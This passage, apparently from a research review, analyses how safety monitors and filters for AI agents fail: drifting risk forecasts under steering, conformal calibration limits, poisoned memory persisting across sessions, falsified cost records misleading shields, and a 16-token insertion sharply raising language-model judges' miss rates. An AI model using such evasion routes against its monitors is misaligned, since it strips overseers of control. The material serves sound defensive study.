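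They collected 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks, fitted the tables to 285 of them, and tested on the other 72.

| Monitor | Violations detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language-model judge, one step at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| The same judge with the last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

SafetyDrift's warnings came 3.7 steps ahead on average. The judge detected slightly more violations when given some history, but it also raised more false alarms, so extra context does not automatically make a judge better at telling violations from safe behavior.

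SafetyDrift's advantage may come mostly from knowing the type of task. Every run in the research and communication category ended in a violation, as did 80% of the data-handling runs, compared with 3 to 4% of the rest. Dhodapkar and Pishori split the runs so that the test set kept these proportions. By this report's calculation, which is not in their paper, a monitor that flagged every run in the two risky categories without looking at any actions would have caught 36 of the 38 violations and raised 4 false alarms in 34 safe runs, exactly matching SafetyDrift's rates. The labels may also exaggerate the risk, because they count an email sent after the agent has read sensitive data as a violation even if the agent removed the sensitive parts first.

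### When steering changes the odds

Both forecasters learn from runs recorded before deployment, and neither paper tests what happens when someone then steers the agent. The analysis below is therefore this report's own. A transition probability in such a chain mixes the agent's choices with the environment's responses:

The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is P(s′ | s) = Σ over actions a of π(a | s, H) · P(s′ | s, a), averaged over the histories H in the recorded runs.

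Steering changes H, so it changes the first factor while the fitted table stays the same. In the payments example, suppose steering raises the probability of a leak at each step from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers the probability of a safe finish from 0.2 to 0.1. The true probability of an eventual leak is now 0.3/0.4, or 75%. A monitor using the old chain still calculates 33%, which is below θ = 0.5, so it doesn't intervene.

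Wang and colleagues describe ProbGuard as making no assumptions about how the agent chooses its actions. The method does work on any agent whose states it can observe, but each fitted chain describes the agent that produced the recordings. They acknowledge that the chain can be wrong if the agent's behaviour depends on history that the abstract state leaves out, which is always possible with an in-context learner. Dhodapkar and Pishori found such dependence even without an attacker. A statistical test rejected the assumption that only the current risk level matters, and a model using the last three levels predicted the next one correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the chain using only the current level. Adding the previous level did not change the monitor's detection or false alarms, but that test used ordinary runs.

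The old chain can still be useful if steering pushes the agent into states that were already risky. SafetyDrift would flag a run on a communication task soon after the agent accessed sensitive data, whatever led the agent to access it. The danger lies in states to which the chain assigns a low risk because the unsteered agent rarely did anything harmful after reaching them, such as those in the system administration tasks with a predicted risk below 5%.

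Refitting the chain on recent runs would bring it closer to the new policy, but collecting enough runs takes time, and anyone who controls some of them can influence the estimate. Assuming the worst possible action at every step would remove the dependence on the policy. In the payments example, however, the assistant can always choose to email the data, so the worst-case probability of a leak is 1 and the monitor would always sound the alarm. Blocking the email, as a shield does, would be simpler. A separate test could check for a growing gap between the predicted and observed moves, which might show that the policy has changed.

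### Long runs without an attacker

An agent can go wrong over a long run even when no outsider is steering it, because its own actions and their results keep adding to its history. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that when staff used an internal model trained for long tasks, it failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. The company paused access to the model. According to OpenAI, a model that works for longer has more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and tests designed for shorter tasks may miss them.

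Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures, trained the model to behave better on long tasks, gave users more visibility and control, and added monitoring of whole trajectories. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour, so developers also need close monitoring and the ability to intervene, pause or roll back. This is OpenAI's account of its own model, and because it made several changes together, we cannot tell from the return to limited use how much the monitoring contributed.

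### When memory outlasts the record

A monitor that reads a whole run may still start the next session with an empty record, while the agent keeps its memory. *MemoryDojo* provides a simple model of this. Let M be the contents of memory after the previous session. When the user makes a request x, the memory software retrieves material c = ρ(M, x) and places it in the agent's context with the request. The agent does the task, producing the trajectory τ. The software then updates the memory to M′ = U(M, τ), where U may summarise, merge or rewrite what it stores.

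A monitor's record of only the current session won't include a false tool result that entered memory in an earlier one. In Tether's terms, restarting the filter for every session would reset T to its lowest value, even though the agent might start with untrusted material already in its context.

The benchmark measures how often such material enters an agent's memory and affects later tasks. It has 155 sequences of tasks, some as long as 60 sessions, which the researchers ran with five memory systems. In the basic test, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent, the planted material entered memory in 61% of runs for one system and at least 98% for the other four. Depending on the system, the agent later retrieved it in 33 to 90% of tasks and carried out the attacker's aim in 8 to 21% of them. After the researchers tuned the planted material to each memory system, the agent carried out the attacker's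 aim in 9 to 46% of tasks, and the attack succeeded in at least one later session in 30 to 71% of runs.

The influence usually weakened over time. In longer sequences that mixed different kinds of task, attacks on four of the five systems succeeded less often after 30 sessions than in the first ten, while the rate for the fifth stayed at about 15% of tasks. When memory already held around 50 harmless conversations, attacks succeeded in only 0 to 5% of later tasks. But a low rate per task can still affect many users. With one system, the attack succeeded in 5% of later tasks but at least once in 45% of runs.

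Restarting the record with each session can also cause errors when nobody has attacked the agent. If a spending counter resets to zero each time, the assistant can exceed its daily cap by splitting payments between sessions. A consent rule will block an export the user has already allowed if the record no longer includes their approval from the previous evening. Developers can avoid both errors by storing counters and consent times outside the session.

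Labels on memory are harder to maintain. The filter could treat each memory entry like a file, giving it the label T when the agent writes it and adding that label back to T when the agent retrieves it. But the labels would have to stay attached through any change the memory software makes to the text. In the tests with tuned material, 37 to 63% of the sessions that retrieved it included entries written or rewritten after the original session, so a label on the first entry alone would often miss a copy. *MemoryDojo* leaves defences to future work, but its basic test gives some idea of how often labels would restrict the agent. A filter that restricted the agent whenever it retrieved planted material would do so in 33 to 90% of later tasks, although the agent acted on that material in less than a quarter of them.

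## How missed violations accumulate, and how blocking changes what comes next

For rules that depend on meaning, such as the one on emailing personal data, even a filter with a complete record has to rely on a judge, and judges make mistakes. A small error rate can still lead to a bad outcome over a long run, particularly if steering makes the agent propose violations more often. Each block may also change what the agent tries next.

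### Missed violations and false blocks

A judge usually gives each proposal a risk score, and the filter blocks any proposal that scores at or above a threshold θ. The miss rate β is the share of violating proposals that score below θ. The false-block rate is the share of compliant proposals that score at or above θ. Raising θ blocks fewer compliant proposals but lets more violations through.

Ray's Theorem 2 uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to show how low a filter's false-block rate can be at each miss rate, given the information it has about a proposal. A filter reaches this limit by blocking whenever that information is sufficiently more probable for a violation than for a compliant action. Combining several judges that use the same information cannot beat the limit. Extra information can't make the best possible filter worse, but a real judge may use it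 badly, as Dhodapkar and Pishori's did.

Ray illustrates the trade-off with an artificial judge whose scores follow two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for compliant actions and 2.5 for violations. To miss only 10% of violations, this judge has to block 11% of compliant actions. Cutting the miss rate to 2% triples the false-block rate to 33%.

### How misses add up over a run

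Let q be the share of the agent's proposals that violate the rule. At any one step, a violation gets through with probability qβ, because the agent has to propose it and the judge has to miss it. The step therefore goes well with probability 1 − qβ, and all H steps of a run go well with probability (1 − qβ)^H. This gives

probability of at least one missed violation = 1 − (1 − qβ)^H.

If a judge misses 2% of violations and 5% of an agent's proposed actions violate the rule, the chance that at least one violation gets through in 100 steps is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. If steering raises the share of violating proposals to 50%, that chance rises to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, even though the judge's miss rate is still 2%. The steered agent reaches the original 9.5% risk in about ten steps.

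The table applies the formula to Ray's artificial judge at different thresholds.

| Miss rate | False-block rate | Risk over 100 steps, q = 0.05 | Risk over 100 steps, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 39% | 99% |
| 2% | 33% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.2% | 65% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 72% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The developer would have to cut the miss rate to 0.2% to bring the steered agent's risk back to 9.5%, and the filter would then block about two-thirds of the honest actions.

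The formula assumes that each proposal has the same probability of violating the rule whatever happened before, that the judge's errors are independent from step to step, and that a block does not affect later proposals. All three assumptions can fail in real runs. For example, a judge might miss every violation in 2% of runs and none in the rest. The risk per run could then never exceed 2%, but a bad run might contain dozens of violations. Even without independence, adding up the risks of the individual steps gives an upper limit of Hqβ on the risk per run. In the example, this limit is 10% before steering and 100% afterwards, so it gives no information about the risk after steering.

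Steering can also raise β without anyone tampering with the judge. Suppose the judge misses 1% of emails that state personal data openly and 20% of those that paraphrase it. If 5% of the violating emails are paraphrases, the overall miss rate is just under 2%. If steering makes half of them paraphrases, the overall rate rises to 10.5%. With q = 0.5, a missed violation within 100 steps is then almost certain. Deliberately manipulating the judge could raise the miss rate further.

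### Setting the threshold from examples

Conformal calibration is a way to choose a threshold that guarantees an average error rate, whatever the shape of the score distribution. The developer collects n known violations and has the judge score them. For a target miss rate τ, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is (n + 1)τ rounded down.

With 99 violations and a target of 2%, k is 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest score. If a new violation is exchangeable with the 99, all orderings of the 100 are equally probable, so the new one is equally likely to have any rank, ignoring ties. The filter misses it only if it ranks among the lowest two, which has a probability of 2%. This is an average over possible calibration sets, so the miss rate for a particular set can be higher.

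Ray's Theorem 4 extends the guarantee to a whole run. If the miss rate at each of the H steps is at most δ/H, the risk over the run is at most δ, because the per-step risks add up. The proof allows for a violation at every step, so steering that only raises q cannot break the guarantee. But a 10% limit over 100 steps requires a miss rate of 0.1% per step, which takes at least 999 example violations and would make Ray's artificial judge block 72% of compliant actions.

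Ray also proves a version that calibrates on whole runs and does not divide the target by H. A run counts as a failure if the filter misses any violation in it. This allows a much higher threshold, but deployment runs must be exchangeable with the calibration runs, and steering that raises q breaks this condition. If q was 0.05 in the calibration runs, a 10% limit would permit a miss rate of about 2%. Steering that raises q to 0.5 would then increase the risk to 63%, as in the central example. Ray does not discuss this case, but it suggests that a developer who expects steering should use the stricter version, which divides the target by H.

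### Ray's calibration results

Ray calibrated 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, 97 of them ordinary user requests and 35 of them attackers' goals. With a target miss rate of 5%, every judge ended up blocking everything. This was due to a shortage of data, so it is little evidence about the judges themselves. Ray used half of the examples for calibration at a time, which left 17 or 18 violations. The method needs at least 19 to choose a real threshold at that target, because (18 + 1) × 0.05 is less than 1.

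At a target miss rate of 10%, a judge built on the language model Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of violations but blocked 78% of compliant requests. At a target of 20%, it missed 13.8%, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, so it may not have met the target. Of the 92 combinations of 23 judges and four targets, 24 blocked everything, 26 had an upper limit within the target, and 42 had a point estimate within the target but an upper limit above it.

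Judges can do much better on easier material. On 60 tool calls that Ray had selected and labelled, a 7-billion-parameter judge with a 10% target blocked only 3% of compliant actions, while a 3-billion-parameter one blocked 58%. The AgentDojo instructions were harder partly because the judges did not see the surrounding history. All of these targets apply to a single action, and a 10% limit on a whole run of 100 steps would require a test with far more violations than any of these had.

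### When the policy no longer matches the calibration

Exchangeability fails when the agent starts to propose different kinds of violation from those in the calibration set. *ConformalGuard* (2026) bounds the effect of a similar shift on filters calibrated to limit false blocks. If the legitimate cases in deployment differ from those in calibration by a total variation distance of ε, the false-block rate can rise from its target α to as much as α + ε. By the same reasoning, if the violations shift by an ε of 0.1, a miss rate calibrated to 2% could reach 12%.

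Experiments in other fields show that the loss can be large. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, used a model that predicts what a robot arm's camera will show after a movement. They calibrated ranges around its predictions to contain the true outcome 90% of the time. The calibration data favoured small movements, and the test data increasingly favoured large ones, which the model predicts less well. The share of true outcomes within the ranges fell from 90.2% to 55.0% under the strongest shift, although neither the model nor the robot had changed. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) describes a similar failure in checking a language model's reasoning. A rule calibrated on arithmetic for a 5% risk had a 14.8% risk on a set of mathematical word problems.

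Mittal and Gupta repaired the calibration by giving more weight to examples that the new policy makes more common. This restored coverage to 90.9%, and they could estimate the weights from unlabelled examples of old and new behaviour. However, the 500 calibration examples then carried only as much information as 73 equally weighted ones. The repair also requires that the old policy sometimes did what the new one does, so it cannot correct for a steered assistant that begins to leak data in a way that never appeared in the calibration set.

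Another option is to recalibrate whenever the policy changes. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) treats each threshold as valid only for the policy that produced its calibration data, and adds an offset to account for the difference between that policy and the next. This is practical when a designer makes the updates, but an in-context learner can change its policy at any step, and an outsider may determine how much it changes.

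*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and keeps the new policy close enough to a known safe one for the old data to remain useful. The method caps how many times more likely the new policy may make any action than the safe policy does, and it sets the cap using the safe policy's record. It assumes that the environment stays the same and that the action probabilities are known. For an in-context learner, the same model with a trusted history could perhaps serve as the safe policy, though the paper does not propose this. Using the model this way would require a second calculation for every action and would limit legitimate learning as well as steering.

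### Why unfiltered logs are not enough

Even a well-calibrated filter can change the agent's behaviour, because the agent reads the filter's refusals. Records of unfiltered runs contain no refusals, so they cannot show how the agent responds to one.

Ray's Proposition 2 proves this with two systems that each make two proposals. Suppose the first proposal violates the rule with probability 0.1 in both systems. If the filter allows the first proposal, the second always complies. The judge gives every proposal the same score, so its scores don't help identify violations. Without a filter, the two systems therefore produce identical logs, and any test of the judge on those logs gives identical results.

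The two systems differ only after a block, when System A makes a compliant proposal and System B proposes a violation half of the time. A filter that blocks only the first proposal makes A safe but leaves B with a 50% chance of a violation. To make B safe, the filter has to block the second proposal as well, which raises the expected number of compliant proposals blocked from 0.9 to 1.4. A developer could not determine which system they have from any analysis of the unfiltered logs.

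If the developer does know how the agent responds to blocks, Ray's Theorem 3 shows how to compute the best filter for a finite model. Let p be the probability that the current proposal violates the rule, λ the cost of a violation and w the cost of blocking a compliant action. Let Γ be the extra future cost that follows a block, compared with allowing the action. The best filter blocks when

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ.

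For example, with λ = 10, w = 1 and p = 0.2, the left side is 1.2. A filter that ignores the future (Γ = 0) would block the action. If blocking pushes the agent towards riskier proposals, so that Γ = 1.5, the filter should allow it.

A filter can block fewer compliant proposals at the same risk if it keeps a record of what it has blocked. In a small model of Ray's, the agent gets a second try after a block. The judge gives this second proposal the same score every time, but the proposal violates the rule with probability 0.6 if the blocked one had a high score and 0.02 if it had a low score. With the risk held at 5%, a filter with a full record blocked an average of 0.55 compliant proposals per run. A filter that used only the current score and the step number blocked 0.86, and one with a single fixed threshold blocked 1.14.

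These calculations take the agent's response to a block as an input. An in-context learner's response also depends on the rest of its history, so someone who can write to that history may be able to turn a system like A into one like B. This is an inference from Ray's model, which does not include steering.

### The same tasks with and without a filter

Ray also ran an agent with a filter that dropped any tool call its judge scored above a threshold. The agent used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and attempted AgentDojo tasks with planted instructions. Each condition had 949 episodes.

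| Filter | Attacks that succeeded | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 0% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 3.2% | 12% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 0.4% | 78% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks by blocking most calls. On the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a filter, it blocked 85% of calls and reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge had a higher threshold and interfered less, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant across the tasks. This comparison covers only two particular settings and does not show that smaller judges are safer.

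A judge's score on fixed examples poorly predicted these results. Gemma-2-9B had ranked a random attack goal above a random user request 81% of the time, which was above average among the 23 judges, whose scores ranged from 66 to 86%. But none of the three thresholds Ray tried with it in the running agent significantly reduced successful attacks. On the banking tasks, the strictest threshold blocked 35% of calls, yet successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144.

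Ray then reran 389 of the episodes and compared each one with and without the filter. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the filter and 5 succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22, so the outcome flipped in 51 episodes even though the net change was only 7.

Some of the attacks that succeeded only under a filter probably did so because blocking sent the agent down a different path. Ray takes these filter-only successes as proof of that effect, but part of the difference may be noise. Ray reports that the agent did not behave identically when rerun, and the number of successful attacks without any filter changed from 45 to 38 on the same tasks. Comparing two unfiltered runs episode by episode would show how many outcomes change by chance.

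### Checks that raised task success

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports a case in which blocking raised task success instead of lowering it. The agent, based on GPT-4o-mini, handled airline bookings in a benchmark whose tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the failures, the booking database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

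The team added four fixed checks that read the database before each change. One blocks a cancellation if the fare, timing or insurance does not permit it. Task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. Blocking helped because the forbidden change would have left the database in the wrong state and made the task fail.

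The results depended heavily on the accuracy of the checks. The cancellation check blocked 161 actions, all correctly, and accounted for most of the gain. A check on baggage allowances was right in only 2 of its 42 blocks. In one task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts. The checks also added little where the tools already enforced the rules. In a retail version of the benchmark, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

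In one task that is close to steering, the user misrepresents the facts to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent handled this correctly in all 16 attempts with the checks, and in at most 1 of 16 without them. The cancellation check relies on the database, not the user's account, so a filter can enforce this rule however the agent's behavior changes.

The comparison with Ray's experiment has limits. Reddy and colleagues tested their checks on the same tasks they wrote them for, and the agent received an explanation when a check blocked an action. Some of the improvement may come from that explanation, whose effect the team did not test separately. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, also improved (from 61.2% to 71.6%), but nobody has repeated that result.

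### Other routes after a block

Dantas and colleagues are more pessimistic. They describe an agent that looks for another way to its goal after each block, often an equally unsafe one, until it runs out of turns. Their main evidence is a study in which a filter caught up to 94% of forbidden actions, but agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely in most settings. They call this gap the verifier tax and give the finding their lowest grade of certainty because it rests on one study.

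*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-weight models on airline and retail tasks, with a language model checking each proposed action. Safe completion was already close to zero without this filter, and adding it did not lower the rate in any of the four combinations of model and task. With GPT-OSS-20B on the airline tasks, for instance, the agent completed 22.7% of tasks without the filter and 23.3% with it, but none safely in either case. The study therefore supports the narrower conclusion that the filter failed to make the agents safe but did not reduce the number of tasks they completed safely. Its clear drawback was that the agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

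Most of the violations with GPT-OSS-20B were made-up customer or order numbers. The agent also made up numbers when there was no filter, so blocking cannot have caused the behavior, though it may have given the agent more opportunities for it. Missed violations adding up over a run could also explain part of the gap. If an agent proposed a violation on each of 15 turns and the filter had an independent 94% chance of catching each one, about 60% of runs would still contain at least one missed violation. Sah and colleagues recommend a fixed check that every identifier has appeared in an earlier tool result, which a history-aware filter could do without a judge.

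Dantas and colleagues suggest why blocks might make an agent worse. Histories that contain refusals may be rare in its training data, so it may make more mistakes after a refusal, and each mistake makes the history even less familiar. In imitation learning theory, errors that start at a rate of ε per step can compound in this way to order T²ε mistakes over T steps, instead of Tε. They present their explanation as a hypothesis, and none of the studies they reviewed tested it.

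Each retry also gives the judge another chance to miss a violation. If every block leads to another violating proposal and the judge misses 2% of them independently, the chance that one gets through is 6% within three attempts and 51% within 35. Ending the run after three blocks in a row would limit the risk from such a sequence to 6%. Sah and colleagues estimated from their recorded runs that this rule would have changed the success rate in only one setting, by a single episode, because only 28 of 1,980 filtered episodes contained three rejections in the same turn. The rule would be more disruptive with a stricter judge. At a false-block rate of 33%, about one in 28 sequences of three compliant proposals would also end the run.

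## When the filter relies on the same history as the agent

Some filters have to read the agent's history because nothing else contains the information they need. In SafeDarkRoom, a grid world that researchers use to test safe in-context learners, the agent sees its own position but not the goal or the hazards. It finds a hazard by stepping on it and receiving a cost. A filter meant to keep the agent off hazards has to work from the same record of positions and costs, so anyone who can falsify that record can mislead both the agent and the filter.

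### A budget and a forecast

The best worked-out filter of this kind protects SCARED, the safe in-context learner that Moeini and colleagues trained to keep its costs within a user's budget. SCARED's training maximises

total reward − λ · Σ over episodes of max(0, expected cost − δ),

where δ is the budget for one episode and λ is the weight of the penalty. The procedure raises λ whenever the worst episode is over budget. Taking the maximum with zero means that episodes already within budget incur no penalty. Moeini and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, this procedure can settle only on a policy that earns the most reward possible within the budget. After training, however, the budget is just another input to the policy. Nothing checks individual actions, and on an unfamiliar task the policy may still choose one that will overspend.

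In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) add that check. An encoder, shared by the agent and the filter, compresses the history and the current state into a list of numbers, Z. The policy uses one projection of Z to propose actions. Four cost critics use another. Each critic is a network that predicts the total cost of the rest of the episode if the agent takes a given action. The filter uses the highest of the four predictions, Q⁺, which makes an underestimate less likely. It then computes

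B = δ − the costs received so far in this episode,

b(A) = B − Q⁺(Z, A).

Here B is the remaining budget and b(A) is the margin of action A. If the margin is negative, the critics predict that the action will lead to overspending.

By default, the filter multiplies the probability of such an action by e^b(A) instead of blocking it. This factor is 0.37 for a predicted overspend of 1 and 0.05 for an overspend of 3. The filter then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the policy gives two actions a 50% chance each, and one fits the budget while the other overspends by 1, the second still has a 27% chance after filtering. If both overspend by the same amount, their probabilities stay at 50%.

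Unlike shields with a fixed set of allowed actions, Q-Barrier therefore offers no guarantee that holds for every policy. In tasks with continuous movements, the filter also chooses among only eight candidate actions sampled from the policy, so a steered policy could give it eight bad ones. Kwon and colleagues also tried a hard version, which removes every candidate with a negative margin or, if all of them have one, picks the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. It performed about as well in most tasks.

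### The one-step bound

Kwon and colleagues proved a limit on how quickly the margin can shrink. Let b′ be the best margin available at the next step, that is, the next remaining budget minus the lowest predicted cost among the next candidates. For any action A that the agent takes,

b′ ≥ b(A) − E − L·ε.

The first error term, E, is the amount by which the critics underestimated the total cost. If they predicted a total of 5, the step had a cost of 2, and the lowest prediction for the remaining cost is now 4, then E is 2 + 4 − 5 = 1. The second term is Lε, where ε is the distance between a dynamics model's prediction of the next Z (in the critics' projection) and the actual value, and L is the most that the critics' output can change per unit of distance. With L = 10 and ε = 0.01, an action with a margin of 2 leaves a margin of at least 2 − 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

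The proof uses the fact that the budget falls by exactly the cost of the step, and the two error terms cover everything else. Over a whole episode, the errors add up, and there is a third term, the selection gap, which is how much more the chosen action is predicted to cost than the cheapest candidate. An average total error of 0.1 per step would permit an overspend of 10 in 100 steps. The team says that the result does not certify the safety of the running system. In test runs, the critics passed a closely related check for underestimation on 70 to 90% of steps, so E was often above zero. The deployed filter also multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the task, so it is more permissive than the theorem's margin.

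### Results against SCARED

Kwon and colleagues compared SCARED with and without the filter on 100 tasks in each of five benchmarks. In SafeDarkRoom and two navigation benchmarks with simulated robots, Point and Car, the goals and hazards were mostly near the centre during training and near the edges during testing. In the two running benchmarks, Ant and HalfCheetah, the target speeds were new but came from the same range as in training. The table gives the filter's effect, averaged over a range of budgets.

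| Benchmark | Change in reward | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | +54.4% | −44.1% |
| Point | +36.3% | −2.1% |
| Car | +10.1% | −1.0% |
| Ant | +31.0% | −74.2% |
| HalfCheetah | −39.1% | −81.3% |

Average cost stayed within the budget except when the budget was close to zero. In the navigation tasks, the filter needed some history before it reduced costs. In Point, the filtered agent had higher costs than SCARED at first but lower costs from the third episode onwards, when it averaged 2.99 compared with SCARED's 4.0. In Car, its costs fell below SCARED's in the second episode.

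HalfCheetah is the exception. There, the filter reduced the reward by more than a third in exchange for a large reduction in cost. Kwon and colleagues suggest that errors in the dynamics model made the filter too cautious. The model's average error was 0.046 in HalfCheetah and at most 0.009 in the other benchmarks. But their other measurements don't support this explanation well. The error changed the critics' output by only 0.043 in HalfCheetah, the smallest change in the five benchmarks, although the units may not be comparable. The filter also doesn't use the dynamics model when it chooses an action.

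### A falsified record of costs

Kwon and colleagues did not test Q-Barrier on a corrupted history. The following analysis is this report's own, based on the filter's design.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent takes twelve steps that each cost 1, but an outsider has altered the cost signal so that each step reports 0.5. The filter computes a remaining budget of 10 − 6 = 4, but the true figure is 10 − 12 = −2. An action with a predicted future cost of 4 then has a margin of 0 and keeps its full weight. With accurate reports, its margin would be −6, and the filter would multiply its probability by 0.0025. If the reports keep halving each cost, the agent can spend 20 before the filter's computed remaining budget reaches zero.

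The one-step bound still holds, but only for the reported budget. If D is the total cost hidden so far, the true margin is the reported margin minus D, which is 6 in this example. Neither error term includes D. The critics may look accurate, because a developer who checks their predictions against the reported costs is using the same false numbers.

An accurate count of past costs would correct B but not necessarily Q⁺. The critics infer where the hazards are from the history, so if some costs are missing from it, they could treat a hazardous area as safe. Suppose an accurate count leaves a budget of 4, and an action will lead to costs of 6. If the false history makes the critics' highest prediction 3, the filter computes a margin of +1 when the correct margin is −2. Taking the highest of four predictions may not help much, because all four critics use the same Z and could make the same mistake.

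The costs hidden by the false record would probably also make SCARED act as boldly as it does with a larger budget, so the agent might propose more violations just as the filter becomes worse at detecting them. If the share of violating proposals and the miss rate both rise tenfold, a missed violation becomes a hundred times as likely at each step. Giving the filter a separate encoder would not fix this if both encoders still read the same record.

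An outsider can also exaggerate costs. If every reported cost is twice the true cost, the filter will treat the budget as exhausted when the agent has spent only half of it. This would make the agent less useful, but it wouldn't cause overspending.

### Shields that learn how the environment behaves

Other adaptive shields estimate the environment's dynamics, such as how well a vehicle brakes, instead of predicting costs directly. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes shields that become less strict as measurements come in. In one example, a train must stop before a fixed point on the track. Its actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. The shield keeps bounds on both unknowns and allows an acceleration only if the train could still stop in time under the worst values within those bounds.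 An expert uses a proof assistant beforehand to prove that this rule is safe whenever the bounds are correct.

The bounds greatly affect how the train can run. The distance needed to stop from speed v is v²/2b, where b is the braking rate. In a hypothetical case with a speed of 40 metres per second, the shield must allow 1,600 metres if its lower bound on b is 0.5 m/s², but only 1,000 metres if measurements raise that bound to 0.8. If the true rate is only 0.6, the train needs 1,333 metres, so it would overrun the end by 333 metres if it began braking 1,000 metres before it.

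Feng and colleagues assume that each reading is the true value plus random Gaussian noise of a known size. Adding a constant to every reading breaks this assumption, and more readings then narrow the bounds around the wrong value. The shield also replaces a bound only when it finds a tighter one. This makes sense for untampered data about a fixed quantity, because earlier bounds remain valid. But a bound that false readings have made too tight will stay in place after the tampering stops.

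Other assumptions do not depend on the readings, so the adversary cannot change them by falsifying readings. In a version for a track of unknown slope, for example, the expert supplies limits on how much the slope can affect the train and how quickly that effect can change along the track. A shield that used only such fixed limits would be immune to this kind of attack, but it would not become less cautious over time.

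*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* by Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) deals with robots whose friction or mass distribution can vary. The shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned in training, and fits the weights by least squares to the movements observed so far. It uses these predictions to remove candidate actions that look unsafe. The policy receives the same weights as an input, so a false observation can affect both the agent and the shield.

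Least squares can be sensitive to a few bad entries. In the simplest case, with a single constant function, the fitted weight is the average of the observations. Nine readings of 0.6 and one false reading of 2.6 average 0.8, which is enough to cause the 333-metre overrun in the train example.

The shield has some protection against false readings because it adds a safety margin whose size depends on its past prediction errors. An isolated false reading would produce a large error, which could widen the margin and make the shield more cautious. But if the false readings consistently describe a plausible robot with better grip than the real one, the shield can predict them accurately and keep its margin narrow. The shield assumes that its observations come from the environment in which the robot is moving, and in this case that assumption fails.

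### What one insertion does to a judge

Language-model judges have the same problem with text. Ray measures their exposure with a robustness margin. Let z be everything the judge reads about a proposal. An attacker may change z by at most ρ, for example by inserting up to ρ tokens into a tool's output. The proposed action and its effects stay the same, so an action that broke the rule still breaks it. The margin η(ρ; θ) is the largest increase in the miss rate that such a change can cause at threshold θ, and η̄(ρ) is the largest increase at any threshold.

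Ray's Theorem 5 concerns a filter that a developer has calibrated on untampered violations to keep the risk over H steps below δ. Under attack, the risk is at most

min(1, δ + H·η̄(ρ)).

With δ = 10% and 100 steps, a margin of 0.1 percentage points doubles the limit to 20%, and a margin of 0.9 points raises it to 100%, where it guarantees nothing. The actual risk, not only the proven limit, grows with the number of steps H, as Ray shows for a run in which every proposal violates the rule. If the judge misses 2% of violations independently, the risk over ten steps is 18%. If an attack adds 20 percentage points to the miss rate, the risk rises to 92%.

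To see how large the margin might be in practice, Ray inserted the same 16-token text into each of the 35 violating AgentDojo instructions and gave them to 11 judges, all with a threshold of 0.5. For eight judges, the miss rate rose by a statistically clear 20 to 60 percentage points.

| Judge | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 5 of 35 | 21 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 5 of 35 | 18 of 35 |
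| Gemma-2-9B | 8 of 35 | 28 of 35 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 10 of 35 | 27 of 35 |
| Nova Pro | 4 of 35 | 25 of 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 of 35 | 5 of 35 |

Larger models were not reliably safer. The results for the other three judges, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were inconclusive. The two Claude models missed fewer violations after the insertion, perhaps because the inserted text looked suspicious, but the difference could be due to chance.

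The test used short instructions without their surrounding history, so it doesn't show how often a running agent would cause harm. It also tried only one insertion, and a better one could have a larger effect. Even the smallest of the eight clear increases, 20 points, would make Theorem 5's limit useless within five steps at δ = 10%. In a separate test on Ray's own set of tool calls, a 3-billion-parameter judge that Ray had calibrated to miss at most 10% of violations missed 3.7% without an attack but 88.9% under the strongest insertion tried.

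Ray's Corollary 3 shows how to restore the original risk limit δ under attack when the margin is small. If the developer has verified that η̄(ρ) is below δ/H, they can calibrate the judge to a stricter miss rate of δ/H − η̄(ρ). For a 10% risk limit over 100 steps, a verified margin of 0.05 percentage points would halve the target miss rate from 0.1% to 0.05% per step. Calibrating to that rate would take at least 1,999 example violations instead of 999, and Ray's artificial judge would block about 79% of compliant actions instead of 72%.

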